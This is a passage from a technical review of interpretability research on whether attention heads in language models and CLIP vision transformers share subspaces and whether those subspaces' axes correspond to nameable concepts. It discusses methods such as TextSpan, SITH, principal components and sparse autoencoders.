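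The choice of measure matters most for the pairs of heads that share the most. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the projection kernel with the coefficient C from the previous section, which gives strong directions more weight. The two measures gave similar rankings across all pairs, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19.

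### Predicting one head from others

Overlap between weights doesn't show whether heads pick up the same information on real inputs. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with ordinary linear regression, predicting one head's keys, queries or values from those of other heads in the same or earlier layers. The test uses about 30,000 tokens of web text per model and measures fit by R², the share of the variation in the target head that the regression accounts for.

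In Llama-3.1 8B, the keys of one other head gave a median R² of 0.57, though the paper also reports this median as about 0.50. The best five heads together gave a mean of 0.76. Before training, the average for a single head was below 0.05.

That starting value matches the random baseline. If a token's contents vary equally in all directions, a random head with k dimensions accounts for a share k/d of the variation in another random head. For Llama-3.1 8B, this is 128/4,096, or about 0.03.

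The comparison with an untrained network is weaker than it looks, because training changes the contents of the stream as well as the heads. Suppose one head reads "red" and another reads "striped", along perpendicular directions. If red things in the data are usually striped, what one head reads will predict what the other reads well, even though their subspaces have nothing in common. A better control would apply random matrices to the trained network's stream, since any remaining predictability would come from the stream's contents, not from what the heads learned.

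The paper also has evidence from weights alone, which this objection doesn't affect. A layer's overlap dimension is the sum of the ranks of its heads' matrices minus the rank of the matrix formed by placing them side by side. It counts how many directions are redundant. Across training checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, it rose steeply for keys, rose more gently for queries, and hardly changed for values.

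A low overlap dimension doesn't establish that the value subspaces are nearly orthogonal, as the paper describes them, because random subspaces that fit into the stream also have an overlap dimension of zero, even though their average overlap is k/d. It is safer to conclude only that training added little sharing between values on this measure. A compression test supports this reading. Reconstructing half of the key heads of Llama-3.1 8B from the others lowered its average accuracy on mathematics tests by 2.0 percentage points, from 36.8%, and reconstructing half of the value heads lowered it by 4.3 points.

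The evidence that heads share subspaces is weaker on the value-output side. This is a problem for naming shared axes, because a concept such as "red" that a head passes to the class token belongs to that side.

### Heads can differ and still share axes

O'Neill and colleagues report an apparently opposite result. They treated each head's query-key matrix as a single point and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance between heads. In a language model with 2.5 billion parameters and 18 heads per layer, they needed 16 or 17 components. Eighteen unrelated heads of equal size would also need 16 or 17, so by this measure the heads have almost nothing in common.

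The two results are compatible, because heads can use the same axes in different ways. If all the heads of a layer read and write within the same 128 dimensions, the matrices that connect the 128 reading axes to the 128 writing axes form a space of 128 × 128 = 16,384 dimensions, which has more than enough room for 18 mutually perpendicular matrices. Subspace overlap is therefore a more relevant measure than similarity between whole heads for deciding whether axes can be named.

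### The dimension of attention outputs

Another approach is to look at what a whole attention layer adds to the residual stream. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 10 million output vectors from a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B and computed their effective rank. They divided each singular value by the sum of all of them, computed the entropy of the resulting shares, and took its exponential. If the outputs varied equally along r directions and not at all along the others, the effective rank would be r.

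Wang and colleagues found that the effective dimension of attention outputs was about 60% of the residual stream's dimension, against about 90% for MLP outputs and for the stream itself. The pattern held across layers, datasets and four families of language models. They also replaced the attention output with its projection onto its leading directions. Keeping 39.1% of the dimensions was enough to recover over 99% of the performance lost by deleting the output, while MLP outputs needed 95.3% of theirs.

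An earlier version of the paper, *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces* (2025), used the 60% figure for a different quantity, stating that about 60% of the directions account for 99% of the variance. The later abstract refers to effective dimensionality instead.

A layer's output could be narrow because its heads share directions or because each head leaves some of its own dimensions unused. Wang and colleagues offer the first as an intuitive explanation, in which the heads' subspaces overlap and so together fill less of the stream. They trace much of the narrowing to the output matrix, which scales down some directions far more than others. But the layer's output would be just as narrow if every head used only 60% of its own dimensions and no two heads overlapped. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, found that heads do leave dimensions unused,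 at least on the query-key side, in models that include two vision transformers. Comparing the sum of the effective ranks of the individual heads' outputs with the effective rank of the layer's output would help to tell the two explanations apart.

Even 60% of the dimensions is too many for people to name one by one. That is roughly 2,450 dimensions in Llama-3.1 8B, and it would be about 610 in ViT-L/14 if the same proportion held there.

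### What vision transformers add

The idea that heads share axes goes back at least to *Multi-Head Attention* (Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi, 2020). For a layer of BERT, an early language model, they concatenated the query matrices of all 12 heads, then did the same with the key matrices. Neither combined matrix was low-rank, but their product was, with a third of the dimensions capturing almost all of the sum of its squared singular values. They concluded that heads learn to focus on the same subspaces.

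The original comparison for BERT had no random baseline, which matters because multiplying two matrices concentrates strength in fewer dimensions even when the heads share nothing. For two square matrices of independent random numbers, random matrix theory predicts that the strongest third of the product's dimensions will hold about 87% of its squared strength. BERT's heads may well exceed this level of concentration, but by less than the original comparison suggests.

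Cordonnier and colleagues then designed an attention layer in which all heads share the same query and key axes. Each head has only a list of weights that set how much each axis counts. This is a Tucker decomposition restricted to diagonal cores. They tried the layer on vision transformers in two ways.

One experiment used small three-layer models trained from scratch on ImageNet. The ordinary model, with 768 query-key dimensions divided between its 12 heads, reached 68.1% accuracy. With 192 dimensions, accuracy was 67.5% with separate heads and 68.0% with heads that shared axes, a gain of only half a percentage point. Training a model with shared axes also doesn't show what heads do in an ordinary model. The same limitation applies to the retrained vision transformers of Klein and colleagues.

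The other experiment addresses the question more directly. Cordonnier and colleagues took DeiT-B, a full-sized vision transformer already trained on ImageNet, and fitted common axes to its existing heads without further training. Accuracy was 81.7% before the change, 81.6% with 512 common axes per layer, 81.3% with 384 and 80.7% with 256. So 256 axes, a third of the original number of dimensions, are enough to reproduce most of what the heads' queries and keys do. But the experiment didn't include a comparison in which each head is compressed separately to the same total size, so some of the reduction could come from dimensions that individual heads never needed.

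*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) compares more than a thousand trained networks, including 500 vision transformers, and reports that a few principal directions capture most of the variation in their weights. This sharing between models doesn't show that heads within a model share subspaces, because 500 networks could have nearly identical weights while the heads inside each used entirely separate subspaces. The sharing between models may also reflect common pretraining. A network fine-tuned from a pretrained one starts with that network's weights and usually stays close to them, so networks fine-tuned from the same model will share directions. If many of the 500 come from the same few pretrained models, as public vision transformers often do, their similarity is weak evidence of what independent training would produce.

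For vision transformers, the experiments support only the claim that the queries and keys of trained heads can be rewritten using far fewer shared axes with a small loss of accuracy. That their value-output matrices share more than chance requires is an inference from language models, where the evidence for values and outputs is mixed. GPT-2 medium and ViT-L/14 have the same random baseline because their dimensions are similar, but they were trained differently.

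The missing measurement would take little compute, because the projection kernel for the writing subspaces of CLIP's last four layers can be calculated from the model's weights alone. To indicate more sharing than chance requires, the result would need to be well above 4 dimensions per pair. The eigenvalues of the average projection matrix would then show whether the excess comes from a few directions that most heads use or from small groups of similar heads.

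## The view that the axes are concepts

The most optimistic view is that the axes a method returns already match properties people can name and only need labels. No published study appears to have tested this by fitting a shared subspace to many heads of a vision model and naming its axes. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* comes closest. It examines whether heads and their singular vectors specialise in relating content to content, content to position, or position to position. These categories are much broader than concepts such as "striped". Support for the view therefore comes from results on single heads, mostly in CLIP models, and from an argument for extending those results to many heads.

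### Why training might produce nameable axes

CLIP learns by matching images with their captions. A direction helps with this if images differ along it in ways that captions describe, and captions mostly describe things people have words for. A head can write along only 64 independent directions, and weight decay penalizes large weights. Training should therefore make the head act most strongly along the few directions that best separate images from the wrong captions. The singular value decomposition ranks directions by this strength, so the leading singular vectors should be the easiest to name.

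Fine-tuning lets researchers observe this on a small scale. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned the value and output matrices in the last four layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14 on photographs of flowers, pets or birds. They subtracted each head's original value-output matrix from the new one and decomposed the difference. The leading directions of change matched phrases such as "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower" after training on flowers, and "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau" after training on pets. A language model judged most of the directions relevant to the new task. This fits the argument, but fine-tuning CLIP usually means pulling image vectors towards the text vectors of the class names. If Gentile and colleagues did this too, the training method would partly explain the match with flower words.

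The argument is also more informative about the subspace than about its axes. Singular vectors are always perpendicular, even when concept directions are not, so a head that processes only nameable concepts could still have singular vectors that mix them. The evidence from single heads could show how much mixing occurs in practice.

### Choosing words that explain a head's output

Gandelsman and colleagues label heads with a greedy algorithm called TextSpan. It needs a set of images and a pool of candidate descriptions, and works as follows:

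1. For each image, record what the head adds to the final representation, as a vector in the joint image-text space. Project the vectors of all the descriptions onto the space that these outputs span.
2. Take the dot product of each description with every output, and compute how much it varies from image to image.
3. Select the description with the largest variance.
4. Remove the selected direction from all the outputs and all the remaining descriptions.
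5. Repeat until the set has the required size.

The fourth step prevents the algorithm from selecting near-duplicates. Once it has chosen "an image with a red color", little of the vector for "a scarlet object" remains.

They applied TextSpan to all 64 heads in the last four layers of a ViT-L/14 from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They number layers and heads from 0. The top five descriptions for head 1 of layer 22 included "a semicircular arch", "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval". Those for head 8 of the same layer described photos with the letters V, F, D, T and X. Other heads had descriptions centred on texture, animals, colours, places or the number of objects.

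To check that the descriptions capture what the heads do, Gandelsman and colleagues projected each head's output onto its 60 chosen descriptions and replaced all other direct contributions with their averages. Accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Each head of this model writes into only 64 dimensions, and the linear map into the joint space can't add any, so almost any 60 descriptions would span most of that space. The accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the descriptions fit the heads, although the researchers describe the projection as reducing a 768-dimensional output to 60 dimensions. Better evidence is that their descriptions gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every set size they tried, down to 10 per head.

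TextSpan also doesn't test whether a head's own axes are concepts, because it starts from a pool of phrases. For example, a head's output might vary in two dimensions, "red" and "striped". If red things in the sample are usually striped, the variance might be 9 along "red plus striped" and 1 along "red minus striped", so the head's leading axis is a mixture of the two. If the pool contains "red" and "striped" but no phrase for the combination, each has a variance of 5, and TextSpan returns both as separate names. Both concepts are in the subspace, but the result doesn't show that neither lies along the leading axis.

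Some heads had no clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the head may not correspond to any coherent property, the pool of descriptions may lack the right one, or several heads may have a coherent role only together. In the last case, a shared subspace might have nameable axes even though the single heads do not. ChatGPT generated the pool's 3,498 sentences, and the researchers then asked for more examples of patterns they had already noticed, such as colours, so a head is more likely to receive a clear label if it deals with a property they had already thought of.

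### A head's principal components

In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) first find a head's axes and then look for words to describe them. They recorded the outputs of every head on 80,000 ImageNet images and applied principal component analysis to each head separately, using the large versions of five models: CLIP, OpenCLIP, BLIP (another image-and-text model), a supervised vision transformer and DINOv2.

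On average, the first principal component accounted for about 50% of a head's variance in the early layers and about 10% in the late ones. If a head's output varied equally in all 64 dimensions, the figure would be 1.6%. Even late heads therefore vary more in one direction than in others, but about 90% of their variance lies in other components. The late outputs also lie on more strongly curved surfaces, which a straight axis can describe only roughly. Towards the end of the network, the number of components needed to explain 99% of the variance kept rising, while an estimate of the number of dimensions that allows for curvature fell.

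Basile and colleagues tested whether the first component captures a head's meaning by describing each head of OpenCLIP's last four layers twice. They ran TextSpan on the head's whole output and a similar algorithm on the first component alone, choosing five descriptions each time from the same pool. For head 8 of layer 22, the letter head, the two sets were extremely similar, with a similarity almost five standard deviations from the average between TextSpan's choices and the whole pool. For other heads the two sets differed substantially, and Basile and colleagues conclude that the role of such heads is spread over several components.

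Some agreement is expected, because both procedures look for directions of high variance and take their words from the same list. The disagreements are more informative, because they show that even within one head, the leading axis sometimes misses much of what the head does.

A name for a component is only useful if it still applies on new images. Basile and colleagues tested this by comparing each head's components on ImageNet with its components on 13 other collections, including digits, satellite photographs, sketches and random pixels. Their measure matches the most similar components from the two sets, one pair at a time, and combines the similarities into a score between 0 and 1. Heads in the first layers had almost identical components on every collection. The scores fell with depth, and in the last layers only a few heads stood out for each collection.

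They describe the roles of specialised heads as surprisingly stable, and some examples support this. Head 10 of layer 23, which they label "numbers", stood out on both collections of digits, and head 7 of layer 22, labelled "seasons", stood out on several collections with scenery. But the overall trend fits poorly with the view that axes are concepts. Components are most stable in the early layers, which deal with simple patterns and have little direct effect on CLIP's output, and least stable in the late layers, where nearly all the naming takes place.

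The scores may overstate the instability, however. The measure allows weighting components by their strength, in which case a change in their order alone lowers the score. If a head has the same two axes on two collections, with strengths 3 and 1 on the first and 1 and 3 on the second, the score is √(18/82), or about 0.47. Similarly, the "numbers" axis could become the strongest on a collection of digits without changing its meaning.

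### Pairs of directions in query-key matrices

Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, apply the singular value decomposition to query-key matrices, which determine where a head looks. The attention score between two tokens then becomes a sum:

x_i W_QK x_jᵀ = Σ_n σ_n (x_i · u_n) (v_n · x_j)

Each set of u_n, σ_n and v_n is called a mode. A token with a large component along u_n attends to tokens with a large component along v_n. A mode therefore needs two names, such as "wheel" for the attending token and "car body" for the token it attends to.

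Pan and colleagues studied 16 vision transformers from six families, including CLIP, supervised models and several that learned without labels or text, such as DINO, a forerunner of DINOv2. They report that many modes are interpretable, linking related objects, parts of one object, or an object and its background. Their analysis extends the view that the axes are concepts to models trained without captions. The interpretations depend on human judgement, because they come from looking at which image patches have large projections on a mode's two vectors.

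The angle between u_n and v_n provides more objective evidence. If the two vectors are nearly parallel, tokens attend to others like themselves. The average cosine between them, weighted by singular value, was high in early layers and fell with depth, reaching about zero in the middle layers of some models. It rose again in the last layers of several models, mainly self-supervised ones. In deep layers, therefore, one name often won't describe both vectors of a mode.

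In the formula, a mode raises the attention score when both projections are positive or both are negative. If the positive ends of the two vectors are "wheel" and "car body", the negative ends form a second pair that also needs a name. After training, the two pairs could serve unrelated purposes.

### Naming singular vectors of value-output matrices

Gentile and colleagues argue for this view most directly. Their framework, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), decomposes the value-output matrix of each head in the last four layers of the same OpenCLIP model. They focus on the writing vectors, project them into the joint image-text space, and describe each as a combination of phrases from ConceptNet, a public collection of 1.35 million concepts.

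Gentile and colleagues found that the simplest way to name a vector, taking the nearest phrase, often captures only part of its meaning. For example, a vector for "a red apple" might be named just "apple" or "red" if the collection has no phrase for both. They therefore approximate the vector as a sum of a few phrases with positive weights. A standard algorithm chooses the phrase closest to the vector, finds the best weights for the phrases chosen so far, subtracts their weighted sum from the vector, and repeats with what remains.

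This reconstructs the vector well but often returns phrases that have little to do with each other. Their own algorithm, COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), therefore also favours phrases that resemble those already chosen. It scores each candidate phrase γ as

score(γ) = r · γ + (λ / |S|) Σ_{j∈S} γ · γ_j

Here r is the part of the vector still unexplained, S is the set of phrases chosen so far, and λ is the weight given to coherence. In the first round S is empty, so only the first term counts.

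With five phrases and λ = 0.3, COMP described the strongest writing vector of head 8 in layer 23 as "pink red" (weight 0.31), "red telephone" (0.16), "red and white factors" (0.15), "scarlet reds" (0.15) and "red background" (0.14). A telephone and a background have only their colour in common, so "red" is a reasonable name for the vector. But the phrases agree partly because the scoring rule favours candidates that are similar to phrases already chosen. In an example with invented numbers, COMP has already chosen "scarlet reds" and is comparing two candidates. "Red telephone" has a dot product of 0.10 with the unexplained part of the vector and 0.60 with "scarlet reds", while "barcode" has 0.20 and 0. The scores are 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.28 and 0.20, so COMP chooses "red telephone", although "barcode" explains more of the vector. If the vector really were a mixture of red and barcodes, COMP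 could miss the barcodes.

The table gives the summary labels for the five strongest pairs of vectors in two heads of the last layer.

| Rank | Head 8 reads | Head 8 writes | Head 0 reads | Head 0 writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellowish | red | clothing | wax and similar |
| 2 | orange | purple | metal | leather |
| 3 | yellow | blue | food | leather |
| 4 | light green | orange | plastic | steel and drink |
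| 5 | brown | yellow-blue | glass | paper |

Each head has an obvious theme, colours for head 8 and materials for head 0. The names of the individual axes are less convincing. Head 0 has two perpendicular writing vectors that are both called "leather", so the name doesn't distinguish between them. Its fourth writing vector combines steel with drinks. In head 8, the writing vectors for red and orange must be perpendicular, whatever the true angle between those concepts, so at least one of the two names is probably approximate.

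The pairs of reading and writing vectors are stranger. Taken literally, the third row means that the more yellow a patch contains, the more blue head 8 adds to the class token. Heads in other sizes of the model have similar pairs, such as reading shades of white and writing black, or reading men and writing women. Gentile and colleagues present these pairs as evidence that the two sides of a head share a theme, which is a weaker claim than that each axis means what its name suggests.

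Still, the themes are well supported. SITH's strongest writing vector for head 7 of layer 22 matched "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter", which agrees with the label "seasons" that Basile and colleagues derived from activations. SITH and TextSpan both connect head 2 of the same layer with places and head 3 with objects. Gentile and colleagues also found heads for colours, places, people and letters in smaller or larger CLIP-type models. The methods are not fully independent, because all rely on a CLIP text network for the words. But SITH uses only weights, while the others use outputs on images, so a quirk of the image collection can't easily explain the agreement.

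### Whether a good match means anything

One objection to all text matching is that it always returns some words, because every direction in the joint space, even a random one, has a nearest phrase. A person who reads five related phrases will tend to see a concept in them.

Gentile and colleagues scored each set of phrases for fidelity and coherence. Fidelity is the cosine similarity between the original singular vector and the vector rebuilt from its phrases. Coherence is a rating from 1 to 5 by GPT-5-mini, a language model, of how well the phrases belong together. "Vintage toaster" and "hiking" would receive a 1, and "cat" and "feline fur" a 5. They tested 5, 10, 20 and 50 phrases per vector. Taking the nearest phrases gave high coherence but low fidelity, which hardly improved with more phrases. The standard algorithm gave high fidelity but low coherence, even with five phrases. COMP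 balanced the two scores better than either method in all four layers, and both of its scores rose towards the last layer. Reading vectors had slightly lower fidelity than writing vectors.

Some vectors couldn't be rebuilt well by any method, even with 50 phrases. The paper doesn't give their number. Gentile and colleagues suggest that these vectors contain noise or other information that can't be put into words. Some of the shortfall may also arise because the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions and the joint space has only 768. Phrases can't rebuild any part of a vector that lies in the 256 dimensions lost between the two.

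They also replaced all the writing vectors in the last layer with their rebuilt versions, and classification accuracy hardly changed on several standard tests. This indicates that the phrases preserve most of what the layer contributes to those tests. But accuracy could hold up even if some axes had no meaning of their own, because a set of phrases can rebuild a meaningless mixture just as well as it can rebuild a single concept.

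Fidelity would answer the objection better if singular vectors were compared with random directions. The published comparisons are only between algorithms and between collections of phrases. By a rough calculation, if ConceptNet's 1.35 million phrases were spread evenly over all directions in 768 dimensions, the phrase nearest to a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.18 with it. The standard algorithm would reach a fidelity of about 0.4 for random directions with five phrases and about 0.9 with 50. Real phrases cluster together, so the true figures could be much lower, but they wouldn't be zero. A larger collection would also fit random directions better, so it's not surprising that ConceptNet gave higher fidelity than the 3,498 descriptions used with TextSpan.

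The most useful baseline would be random axes within the same head's writing subspace. One could rotate the 64 writing vectors of head 8 into 64 other perpendicular directions and run COMP on those. If their names were as coherent and faithful as those of the original vectors, the head's subspace would be about colour, but its singular vectors would match individual colours no better than random axes do.

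Some studies of language models come closer to testing the axes themselves. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) builds on the observation that if singular vectors match the features a head uses, only a few of them should be active on any given input. In a rotated basis, the same activity would usually spread over many axes. The paper decomposes differences in attention in a small artificial model and in Pythia-160M, a small language model. In both, the decomposition became concentrated on a few singular vectors during training. A few large singular values did not fully explain this concentration. The effect was much weaker in some Pythia heads, possibly because they use more features. *Beyond Components* (2025) similarly finds that most heads in a language model act strongly along only a few singular directions on a given task.

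Both results concern single heads, and a sparse pattern doesn't by itself provide a name. But the test requires no words, so it avoids the objection to text matching. Researchers could apply it to the heads of a vision transformer.

### From one head to many

Even if the singular vectors of single heads were concepts, the axes found by pooling the heads might not be. Suppose two heads each write along one direction with strength 2, the first for "red" and the second for "orange", and the angle between the directions is 30 degrees. The joint decomposition returns two perpendicular axes. The first lies halfway between red and orange, with an eigenvalue of 7.46, and the second lies along the difference between them, with an eigenvalue of 0.54. One might call the first axis "warm colours", but neither axis matches "red".

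Unrelated concepts can blend as well. If the second head writes "striped", at 80 degrees to "red" and with equal strength, the first axis again lies halfway between the two. Unequal strengths reduce the blending somewhat. With a strength of 4 for "red" and 3 for "striped", the first axis is only 11 degrees from "red", and the second is 21 degrees from "striped". But in the last four layers of ViT-L/14, the writing vectors outnumber the stream's dimensions four to one, so many of them will have similar strengths and few will be perpendicular to all the others.

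Pooling may also make a concept that many heads use a little easier to find than it would be in any one head. Suppose ten heads each write "red" along the same direction with strength 1, and each also writes with strength 2 along a private direction perpendicular to all the others. "Red" ranks second within each head but first in the joint decomposition, where it has an eigenvalue of 10 and each private direction has an eigenvalue of 4.

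Function may be spread across heads in real vision transformers. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) measures how much activity concentrates in a few heads of a vision transformer with 12 heads per layer, using the Hoyer index, which is 0 if all heads contribute equally and 1 if a single head contributes everything. The real heads scored only slightly higher than random groups of the same hidden dimensions, and the difference was well within the variation across the dataset. If function is spread this way, a head is a somewhat arbitrary unit, and its axes would show only fragments of a concept.

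In CLIP, several heads seem to deal with the same theme. TextSpan labels head 8 of layer 22 "letters", and SITH finds letters in head 11 of layer 23. Colours likewise appear in head 11 of layer 22 and head 8 of layer 23. But matching names don't establish that two heads write along a shared axis. Two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.5 with the phrase "red" can be as much as 120 degrees apart. Even to guarantee an angle of less than 90 degrees, both cosines would have to exceed 0.71. The angle between the vectors themselves, which can be computed from the weights, would show whether the heads share an axis.

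Another way to name a shared subspace would be to apply TextSpan to many heads together. Basile and colleagues show that TextSpan is nearly the same as an established algorithm that picks one small set of dictionary entries to approximate many signals at once. *Head Pursuit* (2025) applies this kind of decomposition to heads in generative language and vision-language models. The signals can come from different heads, so pooling the outputs of all 64 late heads in CLIP would produce a list of descriptions that account for most of their combined variance. The directions chosen this way would already have names, but as with single heads, this would not show whether the subspace's own axes have names.

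If the axes of shared subspaces match concepts people can name, the leading axes should correspond to properties that several heads represent. In CLIP, letters and colours are good candidates. The names given to these axes should also be more coherent and faithful than those given to randomly rotated axes of the same subspace.

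## The view that concepts lie in the subspace but not along its axes

A decomposition of pooled attention heads can find the right subspace but return unhelpful axes. On this view, "striped" and "red" are both directions in the subspace that heads share, but the decomposition returns mixtures of them. One argument for the view is that nothing in a decomposition favors the directions of concepts over rotated versions of them. Another is that a subspace may contain more concepts than it has axes.

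### The rotation argument

Rotating a pair of axes by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example with red and striped patches, changes which images a person would see at each end. Here the unit vector e1 stands for "striped" and the perpendicular unit vector e2 for "red". The table shows the positions of four images on these axes and on the rotated ones.

| Image | e1 (striped) | e2 (red) | (e1 + e2)/√2 | (e1 − e2)/√2 |
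|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-and-white awning | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Zebra | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Tomato | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Grey wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a large collection, the top images for (e1 + e2)/√2 would show things that are both red and striped, and the images at the other end would show things that are neither. For (e1 − e2)/√2, one end would show striped things that aren't red, and the other would show plain red things. Someone who looked only at the plain red things would label the axis "red". That label would be wrong for the awning, which is red but has the same score as the grey wall.

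A decomposition of weights could return either pair of axes. Suppose one head writes along e1 ("striped") and another along e2 ("red"). If they write with equal strength, the singular values are equal and the choice of axes is arbitrary. If the strengths differ, the decomposition returns e1 and e2, but only because these two directions happen to be perpendicular.

With principal component analysis, correlations between concepts matter too. If a and b are the variances of "striped" and "red" across the images, a is at least as large as b, and c is their covariance, then the angle θ between the leading axis and "striped" satisfies

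tan 2θ = 2c / (a − b)

If the variances are equal, any correlation turns the axes by 45 degrees. With a correlation of 0.1, the angle is 32 degrees when one variance is 10% larger than the other, but only 4 degrees when it is four times as large. The argument is therefore weak for a concept that varies much more than any other. It is stronger further down the ranking, where neighbouring axes tend to have similar variances. In the late heads that Basile and colleagues studied, for example, the 63 components after the first each account for only about 1.4% of the variance on average.

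One remedy is to keep the same number of axes but rotate them to make the coordinates sparse, so that each image has few coordinates far from zero. A simple measure of sparsity is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, with a lower sum counting as sparser. For the zebra, the sum is 1 on the original axes and 1.41 on the rotated ones, but for the awning it is 2 and 1.41. Among images like these that contain at least one of the two concepts, the original axes have the lower average as long as fewer than 41% contain both. If red things were usually striped, this method would also select the mixture.

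### More concepts than dimensions

A subspace of rank r has r axes, but a network can represent more than r concepts in it by giving them directions that aren't perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition.

For example, we could place "red", "green" and "blue" in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. To read out a colour, we take the dot product with its direction and set negative results to zero. A purely red patch gives 1 for red. Its dot products with the other two directions are −0.5, so green and blue are both read as zero. Two dimensions can therefore hold three colours without error, as long as only one is present. If a patch is both red and green, the readings for those two colours fall to 0.5, and if all three colours are present, every reading is zero. No two of the three directions are perpendicular, so a pair of perpendicular axes can match at most one of them.

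Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, trained a larger version of this model. It compresses a list x of concept strengths into a shorter vector h and then reconstructs the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Huang and Hahn trained a model with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, to represent 40 concepts in 12 dimensions. The concepts were divided into two groups of 20. In each group, only one concept could be present at a time, and 25% of the time none was. After training, the model reconstructed all but 5.9% of the variance. The two groups occupied perpendicular subspaces of five dimensions each, and within each subspace the directions of the 20 concepts overlapped. Earlier work had emphasised that concepts must be rare for superposition to work, but Huang and Hahn argue that it may matter more that they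 exclude each other.

Concepts interfere with each other more in a small subspace. The typical cosine between two random directions is 0.125 in 64 dimensions and 0.031 in 1,024. If ten other concepts are present with equal strength and random directions, they change the reading of a concept by about 0.40 in the smaller space and 0.10 in the larger one. A low-dimensional shared subspace can therefore hold many concepts only if few of them occur together.

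### Sparse autoencoders on the outputs of many heads

If there are more concepts than dimensions, no rotation can give each concept its own axis. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary with more directions than the space has dimensions, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to language models. For each layer, the method works as follows:

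1. For each token, take the numbers that each head produces before multiplying by its output matrix, and join those of all heads into one vector z.
2. For each entry i in the dictionary, compute an activation f_i = ReLU(w_i · z + c_i), where the vector w_i and the constant c_i are learned.
3. Reconstruct z as Σ_i f_i d_i + b, where each d_i is a learned direction of length one.
4. Train all of these parameters together to reduce the reconstruction error while keeping few activations above zero.

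Each dictionary entry is called a feature. Because z contains all the heads, one feature can combine information from several of them. To find out which heads a feature belongs to, Kissane and colleagues cut its direction d_i into one slice per head and compute

score of head k = ‖d_i,k‖ / Σ_j ‖d_i,j‖

If a feature has slices of length 0.8 and 0.6 in two heads and zero in the rest, its scores for those two heads are 57% and 43%. Splitting the dot product w_i · z by head gives each head's contribution to the activation for a particular token.

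These scores depend partly on the arbitrary scale of each head's value matrix. A larger value matrix makes the head's part of z larger, even if a smaller output matrix cancels the effect on the model, so both the training and the scores would give that head more weight. Multiplying each slice by the head's output matrix before measuring its length would correct the scores. Training on the layer's output instead, as Wang and colleagues do, avoids the problem, but the results can no longer be split simply by head.

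In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, an average of 3 to 21 features were active per token, depending on the layer. Deleting a layer's head outputs lowers the model's performance, and replacing them with their reconstructions instead avoided 76–99% of that loss. The researchers considered about 80% of a small sample of features interpretable.

Kissane and colleagues then looked at the ten features with the highest scores for each of the 144 heads. In only 14 heads were all ten closely related, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic. One head in layer 10, for example, copies digits and completes web addresses. Deleting it harmed each task more than deleting any other head in the layer. This is a good reason to doubt that heads are the right units, but it doesn't show that a head's singular vectors mix its tasks, because a head could have one axis for digits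 and another for web addresses.

The dictionary also revealed a concept that earlier work on heads had missed. In one well-known task, a sentence mentions two people and repeats one of their names, and the model has to continue with the other name. Researchers knew that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what the signal represented. The dictionary's features suggested that the signal represents whether the name first appeared before or after "and".

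Kissane and colleagues tested this without using the dictionary. They replaced the outputs of two attention layers, at the repeated name, with outputs from a different sentence. When that sentence had other names and extra text but the same order around "and", the model kept 93% of its preference for the correct name. When the only change was "alongside" in place of "and", it kept 43%. This confirms that the heads pass on the concept, but it doesn't test the feature's direction, because they replaced whole outputs.

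### Units smaller than a head

A sparse autoencoder describes what heads write but not which tokens the information came from. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced whole attention layers in language models with thousands of much smaller units. Each unit reads along one direction, w_v, and writes along one direction, w_o. Its activation at token i is

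z_i = Σ_j A_ij (x_j · w_v)

where A_ij is the unit's attention from token i to token j. The unit then adds z_i w_o to the output. At each token, only the units with the largest activations contribute. The units learn to predict the original layer's output from its input.

In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replaced the 12 heads of each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1 8B, about 32,000 units replaced the 32 heads of each layer, with 128 active per token. Only the value-output side of a unit is one-dimensional. Narrowing the query-key side made the results much worse, so He and colleagues kept that side as wide as in the original heads and let groups of units share it. They suggest that deciding where to attend may require several dimensions even for a single unit.

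About 25% of the units were spread over several of the original heads. If the other 75% each belong mainly to one head, then heads may use mostly different directions even where their subspaces overlap. In that case, a shared subspace would be weak evidence about which concepts the heads share.

Some units have clear but unexpected meanings. When Llama-3.1 8B calculates 36 + 62, three units together represent the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. None of them represents 36 specifically, but only 36 fits all three descriptions.

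In Pythia-160M, these units scored about as well as sparse autoencoder features on an automated rating of interpretability. The units scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

A related design in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on interpretability, gives each feature its own weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. This also allows a feature to belong to several heads at once.

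### Starting a dictionary inside the subspace

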